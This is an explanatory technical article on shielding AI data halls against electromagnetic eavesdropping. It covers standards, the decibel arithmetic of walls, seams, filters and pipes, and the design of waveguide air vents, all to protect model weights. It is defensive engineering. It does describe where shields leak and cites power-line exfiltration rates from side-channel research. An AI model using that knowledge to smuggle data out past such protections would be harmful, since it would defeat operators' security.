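# Power, cooling and fiber penetrations in electromagnetically shielded AI data halls

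## What a shielded hall is and what has to pass through its walls

A shielded hall is a computer hall enclosed on all six sides by electrically continuous metal, which keeps people outside from picking up the faint electrical signals that computers give off as they work. The US National Security Agency had a specification for small rooms of this kind by 1964. Security planners now propose the same protection for the data centers that train and run AI models. The main secret in these data centers is the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy and use to run the model.

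A shielded hall can't be a completely sealed metal box, because electricity has to come in, heat has to go out and data has to move both ways. Each place where a pipe, duct, cable or fiber crosses the shield is called a penetration, or in some standards a point of entry. Much of the engineering of a shielded hall goes into closing these penetrations, because they leak electromagnetic energy more readily than the wall around them.

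### Compromising emanations

These signals are called compromising emanations. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines them as unintentional signals that would disclose the information a machine is handling to anyone who intercepted and analyzed them. The definition excludes a wireless network's transmissions because they are intentional.

Digital circuits work by switching currents and voltages, and a changing current creates a changing electromagnetic field around its wire. Part of that field travels away as a radio wave (radiation), so the wire acts as a small, unintended antenna. The same switching also disturbs the current that the machine draws from its supply, and the disturbance travels back along the power cord toward the building's wiring (conduction). Gabrielson (1998) compares the result to an accidental telemetry system, with antennas or wires carrying its signals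 outside. A disturbance can also switch between the two routes. A field inside the hall can induce a current on a nearby water pipe, the pipe can conduct that current through the wall, and the length of pipe outside can radiate it again.

TEMPEST is the US and NATO name for the study of these emanations and the rules for suppressing them. It began as a classified codename, and IEEE's *Tempest / Data Security* says people now use it for both the interception threat and the standards written to counter it.

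### What the metal does, in decibels

When a field reaches a metal sheet, it drives currents in the metal that produce an opposing field. The sheet reflects most of the energy, and the rest weakens as it passes through the metal. Slowly varying magnetic fields are the hardest to stop, so specifications require much less attenuation of low-frequency magnetic fields than of radio waves. The floor and ceiling need metal too, because a field can escape through any open side.

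Engineers state the reduction in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale for ratios. The ratio of two powers P₁ and P₂ in decibels is 10 × log₁₀(P₁/P₂), so every 10 dB is another factor of ten. A reduction of 60 dB cuts a one-watt signal to a microwatt, a millionth of its power, and a reduction of 100 dB cuts it to a tenth of a nanowatt, a ten-billionth. Power is proportional to the square of field strength, so the field falls to a thousandth at 60 dB and to a hundred-thousandth at 100 dB. In open space, far from the source, field strength halves when distance doubles, so an extra 40 dB of shielding cuts the range of a given receiver by a factor of 100, for example from a kilometer to ten meters.

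Shielding effectiveness is how much weaker a field is with the shield in place than without it, in decibels. Insertion loss is how much a filter reduces a signal on a conductor, also in decibels. A hall needs both shielding and filters because even a perfect wall doesn't stop a signal that leaves on a wire.

### RED and BLACK

Security engineers divide a site into RED parts, which handle unencrypted sensitive information, and BLACK parts, where that information must not appear. For example, the cable carrying unencrypted data into an encryption device is RED, and the cable carrying encrypted data out is BLACK. In a shielded hall, the metal shield is usually the boundary between RED and BLACK.

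*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI facilities against the most capable states, uses a variant of these terms. Its Red Zones are areas that may process or store protected information, and its Black Zones are areas with no network path to that information. These definitions leave a gap at penetrations, because a cooling plant with no network path to the computers counts as a Black Zone even though the pipe that joins it to the hall can carry an emanation to it.

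### The rule books

The National Security Agency's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994), usually cited as NSA 94-106, sets requirements for rooms meant to keep signals in. Testers put the transmitter inside the room and the receiver outside wherever they can. They check around the door frame, ducts, filters and every accessible joint, and record the lowest attenuation they find as the figure for the whole enclosure. Every line through the shield needs an isolation device, and those on power lines must provide at least 100 dB of insertion loss from 1 kHz to 10 GHz.

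Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705) governs sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the rooms in which US agencies handle their most closely held intelligence. The details are in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021). These specifications also aim to keep information in, but they focus more on intruders and eavesdroppers than on radio receivers. The suggested standard wall is three layers of gypsum board with acoustic filling, and builders must add radio-frequency protection only when a government specialist, the Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority, directs it. In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* concludes that a room built to ICD 705 often depends on its distance from the edge of the site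 and is not by itself secure against radio interception, whereas one built to NSA 94-106 is.

MIL-STD-188-125 was written to protect equipment from a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), the burst of energy produced when a nuclear weapon explodes high above the ground. The pulse can drive damaging currents into equipment over a wide area. The Department of Defense's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Protection for Ground-Based C4I Facilities* (1998) is the part of the standard for fixed command and communications sites; the current edition is a 2021 revision. The standard addresses incoming energy, but it is relevant here because metal attenuates fields in both directions, so pulse engineers and TEMPEST engineers use many of the same devices. Pulse protection also includes surge arresters, but these have no effect on a faint outgoing signal because they conduct only when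 the voltage on a line rises far above normal.

The remaining two are guide specifications, templates with blanks and bracketed values that US military designers edit into a building contract. *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Shielding* (UFGS-13 49 30, 2026), from the US Navy's facilities engineering command (NAVFAC), describes a welded steel enclosure that keeps pulses out. Its default shielding values are 100 dB against electric fields and plane waves from 14 kHz to 1 GHz, and 20 dB against magnetic fields at 14 kHz, rising to 100 dB at 1 MHz. Designers also use it where ordinary TEMPEST shielding is not enough.

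NAVFAC's *TEMPEST [Demountable] [Transportable] [Modular] Radio Frequency Interference (RFI) Shielded Enclosure* (2026), numbered UFGS-13 49 33.70, covers rooms designed to keep signals in. A crew can bolt them together from steel-faced plywood or hardboard panels and later take them apart. The rooms must attenuate electric fields and plane waves by at least 60 dB from 1 kHz to 18 GHz, and magnetic fields by at least 20 dB at 10 kHz, rising to 50 dB at 10 MHz.

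The difference in purpose affects which frequencies are covered. A designer who borrows the pulse specification for an AI hall must provide 40 dB more shielding than the TEMPEST specification requires across most of the range up to 1 GHz. The pulse specification sets no requirement above 1 GHz unless the project changes that bracketed limit, while the National Security Agency's tests continue to 10 GHz.

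### What has to cross

The Department of Defense sorts points of entry into architectural, mechanical, structural and electrical. The architectural ones are mainly doors, and the structural ones are columns and beams, which have several drawings of their own in the department's older handbook, *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures*. The services that keep an AI hall running are mechanical and electrical. Most of the mechanical services pass through the shield in a waveguide below cutoff, a metal tube too narrow for waves under a certain frequency to travel along.

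| What crosses | Form at the wall | Usual treatment in the guide specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Power feeds | Heavy metal conductors | A filter on each conductor |
| Coolant supply and return | Pipes full of liquid | A waveguide, with unbroken metal pipework |
| Ventilation air | Ducts | A honeycomb of narrow metal waveguides |
| Data fiber | Glass strands in a cable | A waveguide, with no metal part of the cable passing through |
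| Alarms and building controls | Low-voltage wires | Signal-line filters |
| Drains and sprinklers | Pipes, sometimes empty | A waveguide, as for other piping |

NAVFAC also tells designers in its TEMPEST specification to keep the number of penetrations low and, if possible, to group them in one area. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center wants electrical utilities to enter a SCIF at a single point, and it bars utilities that serve other areas from passing through the SCIF unless the accrediting official approves a mitigation. These rules are easy to follow in a room with one electrical panel and one air conditioner.

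### The scale of an AI hall

AI data centers are much larger than that. The November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts of IT power, and Colossus 2 in Memphis second, with about 946. IT power is the capacity available to the computing hardware, excluding cooling. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI bases these estimates on satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about four in five of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Colossus 2, that range is roughly 680 to 1,320 megawatts. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

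NAVFAC's TEMPEST specification covers rooms of under 50 square meters and suggests power filters rated at 60 and 100 amperes. On a 480-volt three-phase supply, three 100-ampere filters, one for each phase, pass about 83 kilowatts. The computers at Colossus 2 would need more than 11,000 such sets. No designer would wire a site that way, and a large campus spreads its load over several halls, but the specification suggests no larger filters.

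Almost all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat. Removing one megawatt of heat with water that warms by 10 °C takes about 24 liters a second. If water did all the cooling at Colossus 2, nearly 23,000 liters a second would have to flow out through the shielding and back.

Larger halls also need more testing. The National Security Agency requires at least one set of measurements for every 180 square feet (about 17 square meters) of shield surface, including the floor and ceiling. A room seven meters square and three meters high needs about 11 sets. A hall 100 meters by 50 and eight meters high needs about 740, plus tests of the doors, ducts and filters.

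NAVFAC's template *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures, Welded Type* (2011) also covers only enclosures up to 50 square meters. The pulse specification sets no such limit, but it omits the thermal expansion joints that a large metal enclosure may need, and it instructs designers of larger enclosures to contact NAVFAC before they start.

### What the SL5 draft asks of AI facilities

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025. SL5, or Security Level 5, is a term from a 2024 RAND report on securing model weights. They consider an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Version 0.1, of March 2026, concentrates on measures that an operator has to plan years ahead, including the building.

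The draft calls for Red Zones built to an applicable subset of ICD 705, with walls, floor and ceiling forming a barrier without gaps. Radio-frequency shielding must stop signals from leaving, and dedicated power conditioning must prevent outsiders from learning anything by analyzing the power line. All equipment must use wired connections. Utility penetrations, such as those for ventilation, power and fire suppression, must keep the perimeter intact.

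As a further layer, the systems that work directly on the protected weights go into shielded racks that meet NSA 94-106. Each rack is in effect a very small shielded hall that needs its own openings for power, cooling and data, so the number of penetrations grows with the number of racks.

The paragraphs on construction and TEMPEST contain no decibel figure, filter rating or pipe size. For countermeasures, they refer to a 1992 memorandum, NSTISSAM TEMPEST/1-92, whose title describes laboratory test requirements. According to NIST's *TEMPEST certified equipment or system* entry, certification under that memorandum typically rates equipment at one of three levels, from the highest containment of classified signals to the lowest. These levels help an operator choose equipment but are little help in fitting a chilled-water main through a steel wall.

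Thiergart and colleagues list several of the missing decisions as open questions. They ask whether racks need the full NSA 94-106 attenuation or a reduced version, and whether to isolate weight-handling systems at the rack, room or building level. They also ask how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression that several Red Zones share.

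## Why penetrations leak more than walls

A sheet of steel weakens radio waves far more than any shielding specification requires. A finished hall therefore leaks mostly where builders have cut the sheet, joined it or passed something through it. Pipes and cables need special care because each puts a conductor through a hole in the shield, and that conductor may run well beyond the site fence.

### What a plain steel sheet can do

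A radio wave that enters metal weakens by the same proportion in each equal step of depth. Engineers describe this with the skin depth, δ, the distance over which the field falls to 1/e, or about 37 percent, of its value:

δ = √(ρ / (π f μ))

Here ρ is the metal's resistivity, f is the frequency and μ is the permeability, a measure of how strongly the metal magnetizes in a magnetic field. Each skin depth of metal reduces the field by 20 × log₁₀(e), or nearly 9 dB.

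Mild steel has a resistivity of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ ohm-meters. Its magnetic response fades at high frequencies, so a cautious calculation uses the permeability of empty space, 4π × 10⁻⁷ henries per meter. At 800 MHz, the skin depth is then about 0.007 mm. A 1 mm sheet is about 140 skin depths thick, so absorption alone weakens the wave by roughly 1,200 dB.

No instrument could measure a loss that large. A one-watt source at 800 MHz emits about 2 × 10²⁴ photons a second, so after a loss of 250 dB, fewer than one photon a second would get through. The Department of Defense's *Grounding, Bonding, and Shielding for Electronic Equipments and Facilities* (1987) gives an even higher figure, 12,110 dB for 1 mm of iron at 1 GHz, because it allows for iron's magnetism. Reflection at the surface adds about 60 dB at these frequencies.

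On the cautious figures, a 100 dB wall needs only 0.08 mm of steel at 800 MHz, which is thinner than office paper. Builders usually use plate at least 3/16 inch (4.8 mm) thick because thinner steel is very difficult to weld, according to the chapter *Design and Specification Process* in the US Army Corps of Engineers pamphlet *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) and Tempest Protection for Facilities* (1990).

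Real enclosures fall far short of the calculated values. According to the Department of Defense, a single shield easily reaches 40 dB of attenuation at frequencies above 100 kHz and can reach 70 dB with careful construction, while double shields reach as much as 120 dB. Its handbook also lists measurements from commercial shielded rooms, and in one room the attenuation of magnetic fields at 10 MHz ranged from 61 to 119 dB. Differences in the metal are unlikely to have caused such a wide range, and the department attributes leakage above 1 MHz mainly to discontinuities, meaning any break in the metal.

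### Holes and seams leak according to their length

A field inside the hall drives currents along the inner face of the shield. A current that meets a slot has to go around it, and this detour produces a voltage across the slot, which makes the slot radiate like an antenna. A longer slot forces a longer detour and produces a higher voltage. The slot's width has little effect on the voltage because it barely changes the detour.

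According to the Department of Defense, a slot at least a quarter of a wavelength long radiates very efficiently, and one shorter than a hundredth of a wavelength radiates poorly. At 1 GHz, where the wavelength is 30 cm, these lengths are 75 mm and 3 mm. At 10 GHz they are 7.5 mm and 0.3 mm.

An opening's area is a poor guide to how much it leaks. A crack 100 mm long and 0.05 mm wide has about the same area as a round hole 2.5 mm across. At 1 GHz the crack is a third of a wavelength long and radiates efficiently, while the hole is less than a hundredth of a wavelength across and leaks much less. An inspector would probably notice the hole but miss the crack. A crack that cuts across the flow of current also leaks more than one that runs along it.

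Bolts, rivets and spot welds help by dividing one long slot into several short ones. The handbook reports that an overlapping aluminum joint with fasteners 25 mm apart provided about 12 dB less shielding at 200 MHz than the same joint with a metal mesh gasket. With fasteners 250 mm apart, it provided about 30 dB less than the gasketed joint.

NAVFAC applies the same principle to the cabinets that hold power filters. The gap between cover screws on the side where the filtered conductors enter the enclosure must not exceed about a tenth of the wavelength at the highest protected frequency. That is 30 mm at 1 GHz but only 3 mm at 10 GHz, less than the width of most screw heads, so at the higher frequency a continuous gasket has to close the gaps between the screws.

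The opening for a large coolant pipe far exceeds these limits. A 200 mm hole is two-thirds of a wavelength wide at 1 GHz, so it leaks heavily unless the builder turns it into a deep, narrow metal tube or divides it into many such tubes.

### A conductor carries the field through the hole

A wire that leaves the hall through an insulated hole picks up the field inside and radiates it outside, as a water pipe can. Making the hole smaller hardly helps. A small empty hole blocks long waves, but a wire running through it forms a pair of conductors with the metal rim, like the core and sheath of a television cable, and such a pair can carry a signal at any frequency.

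A conductor passing through the shield leaks less if it touches the shield all the way around. When a metal pipe is welded to the wall around its whole circumference, current arriving along the pipe's outer surface spreads over the inner face of the shield. The skin effect keeps it there, so very little reaches the other side. A power conductor can't be joined to the shield this way because that would cause a short circuit. It needs a filter, which passes the supply current and blocks higher frequencies.

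Even a short piece of metal can weaken a shield if it passes through it. The Department of Defense warns against metal door-latch shafts because the risk rises severely at frequencies where the shaft resonates. A thin rod resonates when it is about half a wavelength long, which is 15 cm at 1 GHz. The department prefers an insulating shaft inside a narrow metal tube. If the shaft has to be metal, the department wants a close-fitting gasket or spring fingers to connect it to the shield.

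NAVFAC bans all conductors from the tubes that carry air, piping and fiber through the wall. The ban covers electrical wiring, the rods that operate louvers, metal hoses and the metal strength members inside some fiber cables.

Suppose a wall weakens a signal by 100 dB, but an untreated control wire running through it lets out a copy only 40 dB weaker than the unshielded signal. A receiver outside then picks up a million times more power from the wire than through the wall, so thicker steel would make no practical difference. The actual figure for any wire depends on its length, the signal's frequency and what the wire connects to.

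### Conducted signals can leave the guarded site

A radio signal in open space spreads out as it travels and loses 40 dB between 10 meters and a kilometer from the source. A cable confines the signal, which then loses a roughly fixed number of decibels per meter. On a line that loses 10 dB per kilometer, the signal loses about 10 dB over the same distance.

Over a long enough distance, a signal weakens more along a cable than it would by radio, because each further kilometer of cable removes the same number of decibels, whereas a radio signal loses only 6 dB each time its distance doubles. Cable losses also rise with frequency, and transformers, branch circuits and electrical noise from other equipment weaken or mask the signal further. Conducted leakage is therefore most serious at low frequencies and over the first few hundred meters, which may be enough to reach a substation or pumping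 station.

Operators often rely on distance as well as shielding, and guards can keep receivers away from the building. A conductor that passes under the fence bypasses this protection because it carries the signal to a place where nobody checks for receivers.

*PowerHammer* (Guri, Zadov and colleagues, 2018) measured how fast malicious software could send data out of a computer through a building's electrical wiring. The software reached 1,000 bits per second on the circuit feeding the computer and 10 bits per second at the building's main panel. The hundredfold drop shows how much ordinary wiring can degrade such a signal within one building.

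Higher rates are possible. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) estimates that power lines can carry several megabits per second or more if someone has added transmitting hardware, since household power-line modems already work at such speeds. The paper is a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. For an attack without added hardware, it uses the 2018 figure of 1,000 bits per second. All these rates are for deliberate transmission. An accidental emanation is usually harder to read, because nobody has designed it for a receiver.

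### How leaks add up

The Department of Defense treats each defect as a path in parallel with the path through the metal. The field at a distant receiver is the sum of the fields from all these paths, so it depends on their phases (whether the waves' peaks arrive together).

Suppose N leaks each produce a field of strength E at the receiver. If the peaks arrive together, the total field is N × E and the power is N² times that of one leak, a rise of 20 × log₁₀(N) dB. If the phases are random, the waves partly cancel and the average power is N times that of one leak, a rise of 10 × log₁₀(N) dB.

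| Equal leaks | Rise with random phases | Rise with aligned phases | Overall shielding if each leak alone would give 100 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 dB | 0 dB | 100 dB |
| 10 | 10 dB | 20 dB | 80 to 90 dB |
| 100 | 20 dB | 40 dB | 60 to 80 dB |
| 1,000 | 30 dB | 60 dB | 40 to 70 dB |

Random phases are the better assumption at high frequencies. At 1 GHz, a 15 cm difference in path length turns a peak into a trough, so leaks scattered over a large wall have unrelated phases. At 100 kHz, the wavelength is 3 km, much longer than the hall, and leaks that carry a signal from the same source can be nearly in phase.

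The rule applies to a receiver that is about equally far from all the leaks. A test antenna close to one filter mostly picks up that filter's leakage. Each of 1,000 filters could therefore pass at 100 dB while the hall as a whole had only 70 dB of shielding against a distant receiver. The National Security Agency's practice of recording the lowest single reading for the whole enclosure does not fully account for the combined leakage. The error is a few decibels in a small room with a few penetrations, but it could be tens of decibels in a large hall.

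When the leaks are unequal, the worst one usually dominates. If one penetration provides 60 dB of shielding and a hundred others provide 100 dB each, and the leaks add with random phases, the hundred together reduce the overall shielding by less than 0.1 dB. Improving them would waste money until someone fixes the 60 dB penetration.

### Evidence from finished rooms

*SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2*, published in *In Compliance Magazine*, compares measurements from two completed facilities. Its author, Joel Kellogg, works for ETS-Lindgren, a manufacturer of shielded rooms. One facility followed NSA 94-106 and had metal on all six sides. The other had the foil-lined wall from the ICD 705 specifications, and its designers added shielding to the floor and ceiling.

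Testers used the IEEE 299 standard method at both facilities. Kellogg compared the foil facility's results at 90 MHz, 900 MHz and 6 GHz with the other facility's at 100 MHz, 1 GHz and 10 GHz. The foil facility shielded less well by an average of at least 55 dB, and by up to 80 dB. Its builders had not yet put up the last layer of drywall, whose screws would pierce the foil and probably reduce the shielding further.

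The comparison is good evidence that foil construction performs much worse, but it doesn't show how much an untreated penetration leaks. The foil facility had shielded doors, filters on its power and building-control lines, and waveguides for its air and plumbing. It also had windows, and shielded windows typically provide only 40 to 80 dB at 10 GHz. The project required only 10 to 30 dB, so its builders had little reason to aim higher.

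The foil manufacturer's own tests do support the argument about seams and holes. A small sample in ideal conditions provided more than 100 dB of shielding from 100 MHz to about 1.5 GHz. If the material performs that well at 900 MHz, much of the shortfall there must come from how people cut, joined and pierced it, or from the windows.

Test requirements show where specialists expect to find leaks. In addition to the test points in NSA 94-106, NAVFAC requires measurements around doors and covers and at handles, latches, air vents, power filters, and telephone and control-line filters. Testers must also measure wherever a pipe, tube or bolt passes through the shield. The final test must come after the electrical and other utility penetrations are complete, because a good result from an empty shell would be weak evidence about the finished room.

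The Corps of Engineers draws on construction experience in *Design and Specification Process*. It allows only three kinds of opening in a shield (waveguides, electrical filters and shielded doors) and lists common problems with each:

- **Waveguides:** Some utility entries and exhausts are too wide for a single tube to block the required frequencies. Honeycomb air vents can melt when a welder attaches them, because solder or brazing holds their cells together.
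- **Filters:** High-power filters overheat when the load is uneven between phases, and their insulation can break down. Some leak oil, some are too small to meet the required attenuation, and installers sometimes connect them backwards.
- **Doors:** People use doors constantly and often misuse them, so their electrical seals degrade faster than any other part.

The Corps gives no failure rates or measurements for these problems, and it wrote mainly about buildings that had to survive an electromagnetic pulse. The list shows what experienced engineers had learned to look for, but not which fault is most common.

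### Where the wall itself or a door is the weak point

Doors can leak more than pipes and cables, and the same chapter calls them the "single weakest link" in a shielding system. Rows of springy metal fingers make contact around the edge of a shielded door, and these bend, wear and collect dirt. The Corps specifies doors with at least 10 dB more attenuation than the rest of the building to allow for this decline. For the main entrance, it recommends two interlocked doors joined by a steel corridor about 15 meters long.

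Pipes and cables still need separate attention in an AI hall because a hall may have a handful of doors but hundreds of service penetrations, and their number grows with the power and cooling load. A faulty filter can also pass a signal into a cable that leaves the site, while a faulty door seal leaks near the building, where guards can control who gets close.

Seams can also add up to a serious leak. Covering the previous section's hall, which measures 100 by 50 by 8 meters, with sheets of 2.5 by 1.25 meters would create nearly 15 kilometers of joints. Welding makes the metal continuous if every weld is sound. According to *Design and Specification Process*, bolted and riveted structures had failed in practice to meet requirements above 50 dB, despite manufacturers' claims. NAVFAC now recommends bolted rooms where a facility needs only 50 dB of protection for a short service life.

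To find bad joints, testers send a radio-frequency current over the outside of the shield and run a hand-held detector along the seams. A crack disturbs the current and produces a strong local magnetic field. NAVFAC requires a repair wherever the reading jumps by more than 10 dB.

Slowly varying magnetic fields are a real exception, because they pass through the metal itself. The skin depth grows as the frequency falls, and at low frequencies iron reflects almost none of a magnetic field from a nearby source. The Department of Defense calculated the total effect for an iron sheet 0.25 mm thick, with the source about 30 cm away:

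| Frequency | Calculated magnetic shielding |
|---|---|
| 60 Hz | 3 dB |
| 1 kHz | 15 dB |
| 10 kHz | 52 dB |
| 150 kHz | 179 dB |
| 1 MHz | 391 dB |

Thickness helps a great deal at 60 Hz. The handbook gives 99 dB for iron 7.6 mm thick, and the same formula gives about 60 dB for a 4.8 mm plate, assuming iron with a permeability 1,000 times that of empty space. For a 4.8 mm plate of steel with a fifth of that permeability and somewhat lower conductivity, it gives only about 20 dB.

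Low-frequency leakage is real, but it has a short range and a low capacity. Guri and colleagues cite an earlier demonstration, ODINI, in which slow magnetic signals from a computer escaped from a metal cage. Close to a compact source, however, a magnetic field falls with the cube of distance, so each doubling costs 18 dB. MIRI adds that these frequencies can carry little data. The limit comes from the Shannon–Hartley theorem:

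C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the maximum data rate in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. In a band 1 kHz wide, a signal as strong as the noise can carry at most 1,000 bits per second. A signal in a band 1 GHz wide could carry a million times as much at the same signal-to-noise ratio.

### Faults of workmanship

A well-designed shield can still leak because electricians, plumbers and ventilation contractors make holes in it. *In Compliance Magazine* describes ceilings from which contractors hang pipes, ducts and cable trays on threaded rods. There may be hundreds or thousands of these rods, and each one passes through the shielding. A plumber probably doesn't know how to treat them the way a shielding company would.

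Other faults come from mistaken assumptions. Some projects filter every power line but leave the data lines unfiltered because they enter through a concrete floor laid on the ground, though signals can still escape along those wires. Designers also run pipes for other parts of the building through the secure area, and each pipe adds two penetrations for a service the room doesn't use. When an installer tries to bond the shield to an existing pipe or conduit, paint and construction debris can prevent electrical contact. A plastic pipe can't be bonded at all, so it leaves a hole in the shield.

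The Department of Defense warns against grounding a shielded cable's outer braid inside a sealed box, because the braid then carries any current on it through the wall. The installer should instead bond the braid to the box's metal wall, all the way around, where the cable enters.

Filters are especially sensitive to mounting. A filter weakens only the signal that passes through it. If its input and output wires run close together, the field around one set induces a signal in the other, bypassing the filter. If that induced signal is only 50 dB weaker than the original, a filter rated at 100 dB provides only about 50 dB of attenuation. NAVFAC therefore puts the input and output terminals in separate compartments, divided by a metal barrier, and requires separate conduits for the wires on each side. On the protected side, the conduit must be rigid metal with fully welded joints.

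Cables added later can make a shield leak even if it passed its first test. An empty tube intended for fiber is a convenient route for a technician who needs to run one more copper wire. The Corps's *Design and Specification Process* requires notices on these tubes that forbid any other use. It also calls for a list of approved penetrations in the construction drawings and requires the contractor to repair any unauthorized hole without charge. Maintenance can also open a leakage path, so NAVFAC requires metal covers for large pipes while workers have them open.

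## Air vents built from waveguides below cutoff

A ventilation panel for a shielded hall consists of thousands of narrow metal tubes set side by side, each acting as a waveguide below cutoff. Air flows through the tubes, but radio waves with wavelengths longer than about twice a tube's width die away inside them.

### How a narrow tube stops a wave

At high enough frequencies, a hollow metal tube carries radio waves with little loss. Ron Brewer's *Shielding* (Electronic Design, 2001) gives a loss of 0.02 to 0.12 dB per meter for a two-inch copper tube at 10 GHz. The same tube blocks lower frequencies because its walls limit the shape of the field inside.

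An electric field can't run along the surface of a good conductor. In a rectangular tube, the field therefore has to rise from zero at one side wall and fall back to zero at the other, which takes at least half a wavelength. A wave whose half-wavelength is greater than the tube's width doesn't fit. The lowest frequency that does fit is the cutoff frequency, fc. For air-filled tubes:

Round: fc = 175.8 / D

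Rectangular: fc = 150 / a

Here fc is in gigahertz, D is the inside diameter and a is the longer side of the opening, both in millimeters.

Below cutoff, some of the field still enters the tube, but it weakens by the same proportion in each equal step along it. For a tube of length L, the attenuation in decibels at frequency f is:

Round: A = 32 × (L / D) × √(1 − (f / fc)²)

Rectangular: A = 27.3 × (L / a) × √(1 − (f / fc)²)

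Far below cutoff, the field in a rectangular tube falls by a factor of e^π, or about 23 (27.3 dB), over a length equal to the tube's width. In a round tube, it falls by a factor of about 40 (32 dB) over one diameter. Both figures come from the same boundary condition at the tube walls.

The tube blocks the wave by reflecting it rather than absorbing it, so neither formula includes the metal's resistivity. The decaying field stores energy near the tube's mouth and returns it in each cycle, sending nearly all of it back toward its source. The reflected energy stays in the hall until the equipment and walls absorb it or it escapes through another leak.

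The square-root factor reduces the attenuation as the frequency approaches cutoff. It equals 0.94 at a third of the cutoff frequency, 0.87 at half and 0.44 at nine-tenths. The 1988 handbook *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures* lets designers ignore the factor below a third of cutoff, where the error is at most 6 percent. The Department of Defense's grounding handbook, *MIL-HDBK-419A*, limits the formulas to air-filled tubes at least three times as long as they are wide.

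### From one tube to a honeycomb

A round tube 100 mm across has a cutoff frequency of about 1.76 GHz. If it is 500 mm long, or five diameters, it attenuates a 1 GHz signal by about 130 dB. It provides no useful attenuation at 10 GHz, which is so far above cutoff that the wave travels through the tube.

NAVFAC's pulse specification allows openings of up to 101.6 mm, which is reasonable for a shield that only has to work up to 1 GHz. The TEMPEST specification extends to 18 GHz, and openings that large in a TEMPEST hall would let most of that range through.

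Shielding against higher frequencies requires narrower tubes, so a vent needs a great many of them to pass enough air. Manufacturers make honeycomb panels by joining thin metal strips into hexagonal cells. Brewer puts the open area of such a panel at about 97 percent in a later article, *Large aperture arrays can present special shielding challenges*.

A cell 6.35 mm (a quarter of an inch) wide has a cutoff near 27.7 GHz if the designer treats it as a round tube. At 10 GHz, it provides about 119 dB if the panel is 25.4 mm deep, but only about 60 dB if the panel is 12.7 mm deep. The table applies the same formula to several of the cell sizes and depths that NAVFAC lists:

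| Cell width | Panel depth | Depth ÷ width | One cell at 10 GHz | One cell at 18 GHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.17 mm | 12.7 mm | 4 | 126 dB | 121 dB |
| 4.76 mm | 19.0 mm | 4 | 123 dB | 112 dB |
| 4.76 mm | 25.4 mm | 5.3 | 164 dB | 149 dB |
| 6.35 mm | 12.7 mm | 2 | 60 dB | 49 dB |
| 6.35 mm | 25.4 mm | 4 | 119 dB | 97 dB |

Real honeycomb cells may be wider than their nominal size, which lowers their cutoff frequency. Faust and Aloi (2018), in *Analysis, Modeling, and Measurement of Shielding Effectiveness for a Cylindrical Waveguide*, tested a commercial tube with a honeycomb insert of nominally 6.35 mm cells. They calculated a cutoff of about 30 GHz but measured one near 25 GHz, using an antenna on each side of a shielded wall. The three cells they measured averaged about 7.5 mm wide.

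That error matters well below cutoff too. With the insert's depth of 25.4 mm, the wider cells reduce the calculated attenuation of a single cell at 10 GHz from 130 to 108 dB. (Faust and Aloi measured from corner to corner, so their nominal cell is slightly narrower than the table's.)

### Why a panel leaks more than one cell

The formulas describe a single tube, but every cell in a panel leaks a little of the signal. Neighboring cells are much less than half a wavelength apart at the frequencies in question, so their leaks add nearly in phase.

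The simple correction in Electronic Design is to subtract 10 × log₁₀(n) dB from the attenuation of one cell, where n is the number of closely spaced cells. Its example is a panel 20 inches square and half an inch deep, with cells an eighth of an inch wide. It gives a count of 3,260 cells, a correction of 35 dB and a panel attenuation of about 90 dB.

The article's cell count is too low by a factor of ten because it uses 0.1227 square inches, rather than 0.0123, as the area of a circle an eighth of an inch across. The panel has about 32,600 cells, so the rule subtracts 45 dB, leaving a little over 80 dB.

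Brewer's later article uses a larger correction of 20 × log₁₀(n) but counts only the cells within half a wavelength of one another. At 1 GHz, a circle with a radius of half a wavelength would contain about 8,900 of the same cells. The rule would then subtract 79 dB and leave 49 dB.

Brewer points out that this rule fails too. Under the rule, smaller cells would reduce the shielding because more of them fit inside the circle, but in practice they don't. He cites Bereuter and Chang (1982), who calculated the field that passes through an infinitely large honeycomb. A rule that subtracts something for every cell in the panel would give an infinite honeycomb no shielding.

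The rules are wrong partly because they are based only on the energy that escapes. A larger panel lets out more energy in total, but it also covers a larger opening, which would let out more energy without the panel. Shielding effectiveness compares the energy that escapes with and without the panel, so it does not necessarily keep falling as the panel grows.

Faust and Aloi tested a formula that instead adds 10 × log₁₀(N) dB of shielding. It starts with one opening of fixed size and divides it into N cells, whereas Brewer starts with one cell and adds more beside it. Below cutoff, the formula predicted more shielding than they measured or simulated.

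Published figures for whole panels also differ widely. *MIL-HDBK-419A* lists 45 dB at 100 kHz, 57 dB at 100 MHz and 47 dB at 2.2 GHz for a steel honeycomb with eighth-inch cells half an inch long. The single-cell formula gives 128 dB for the same cells at low frequencies. ETS-Lindgren's *EMI/RFI Waveguide Air Vents* (2026), a manufacturer's datasheet, gives 120 dB from 100 kHz to 18 GHz for steel panels with cells of the same width.

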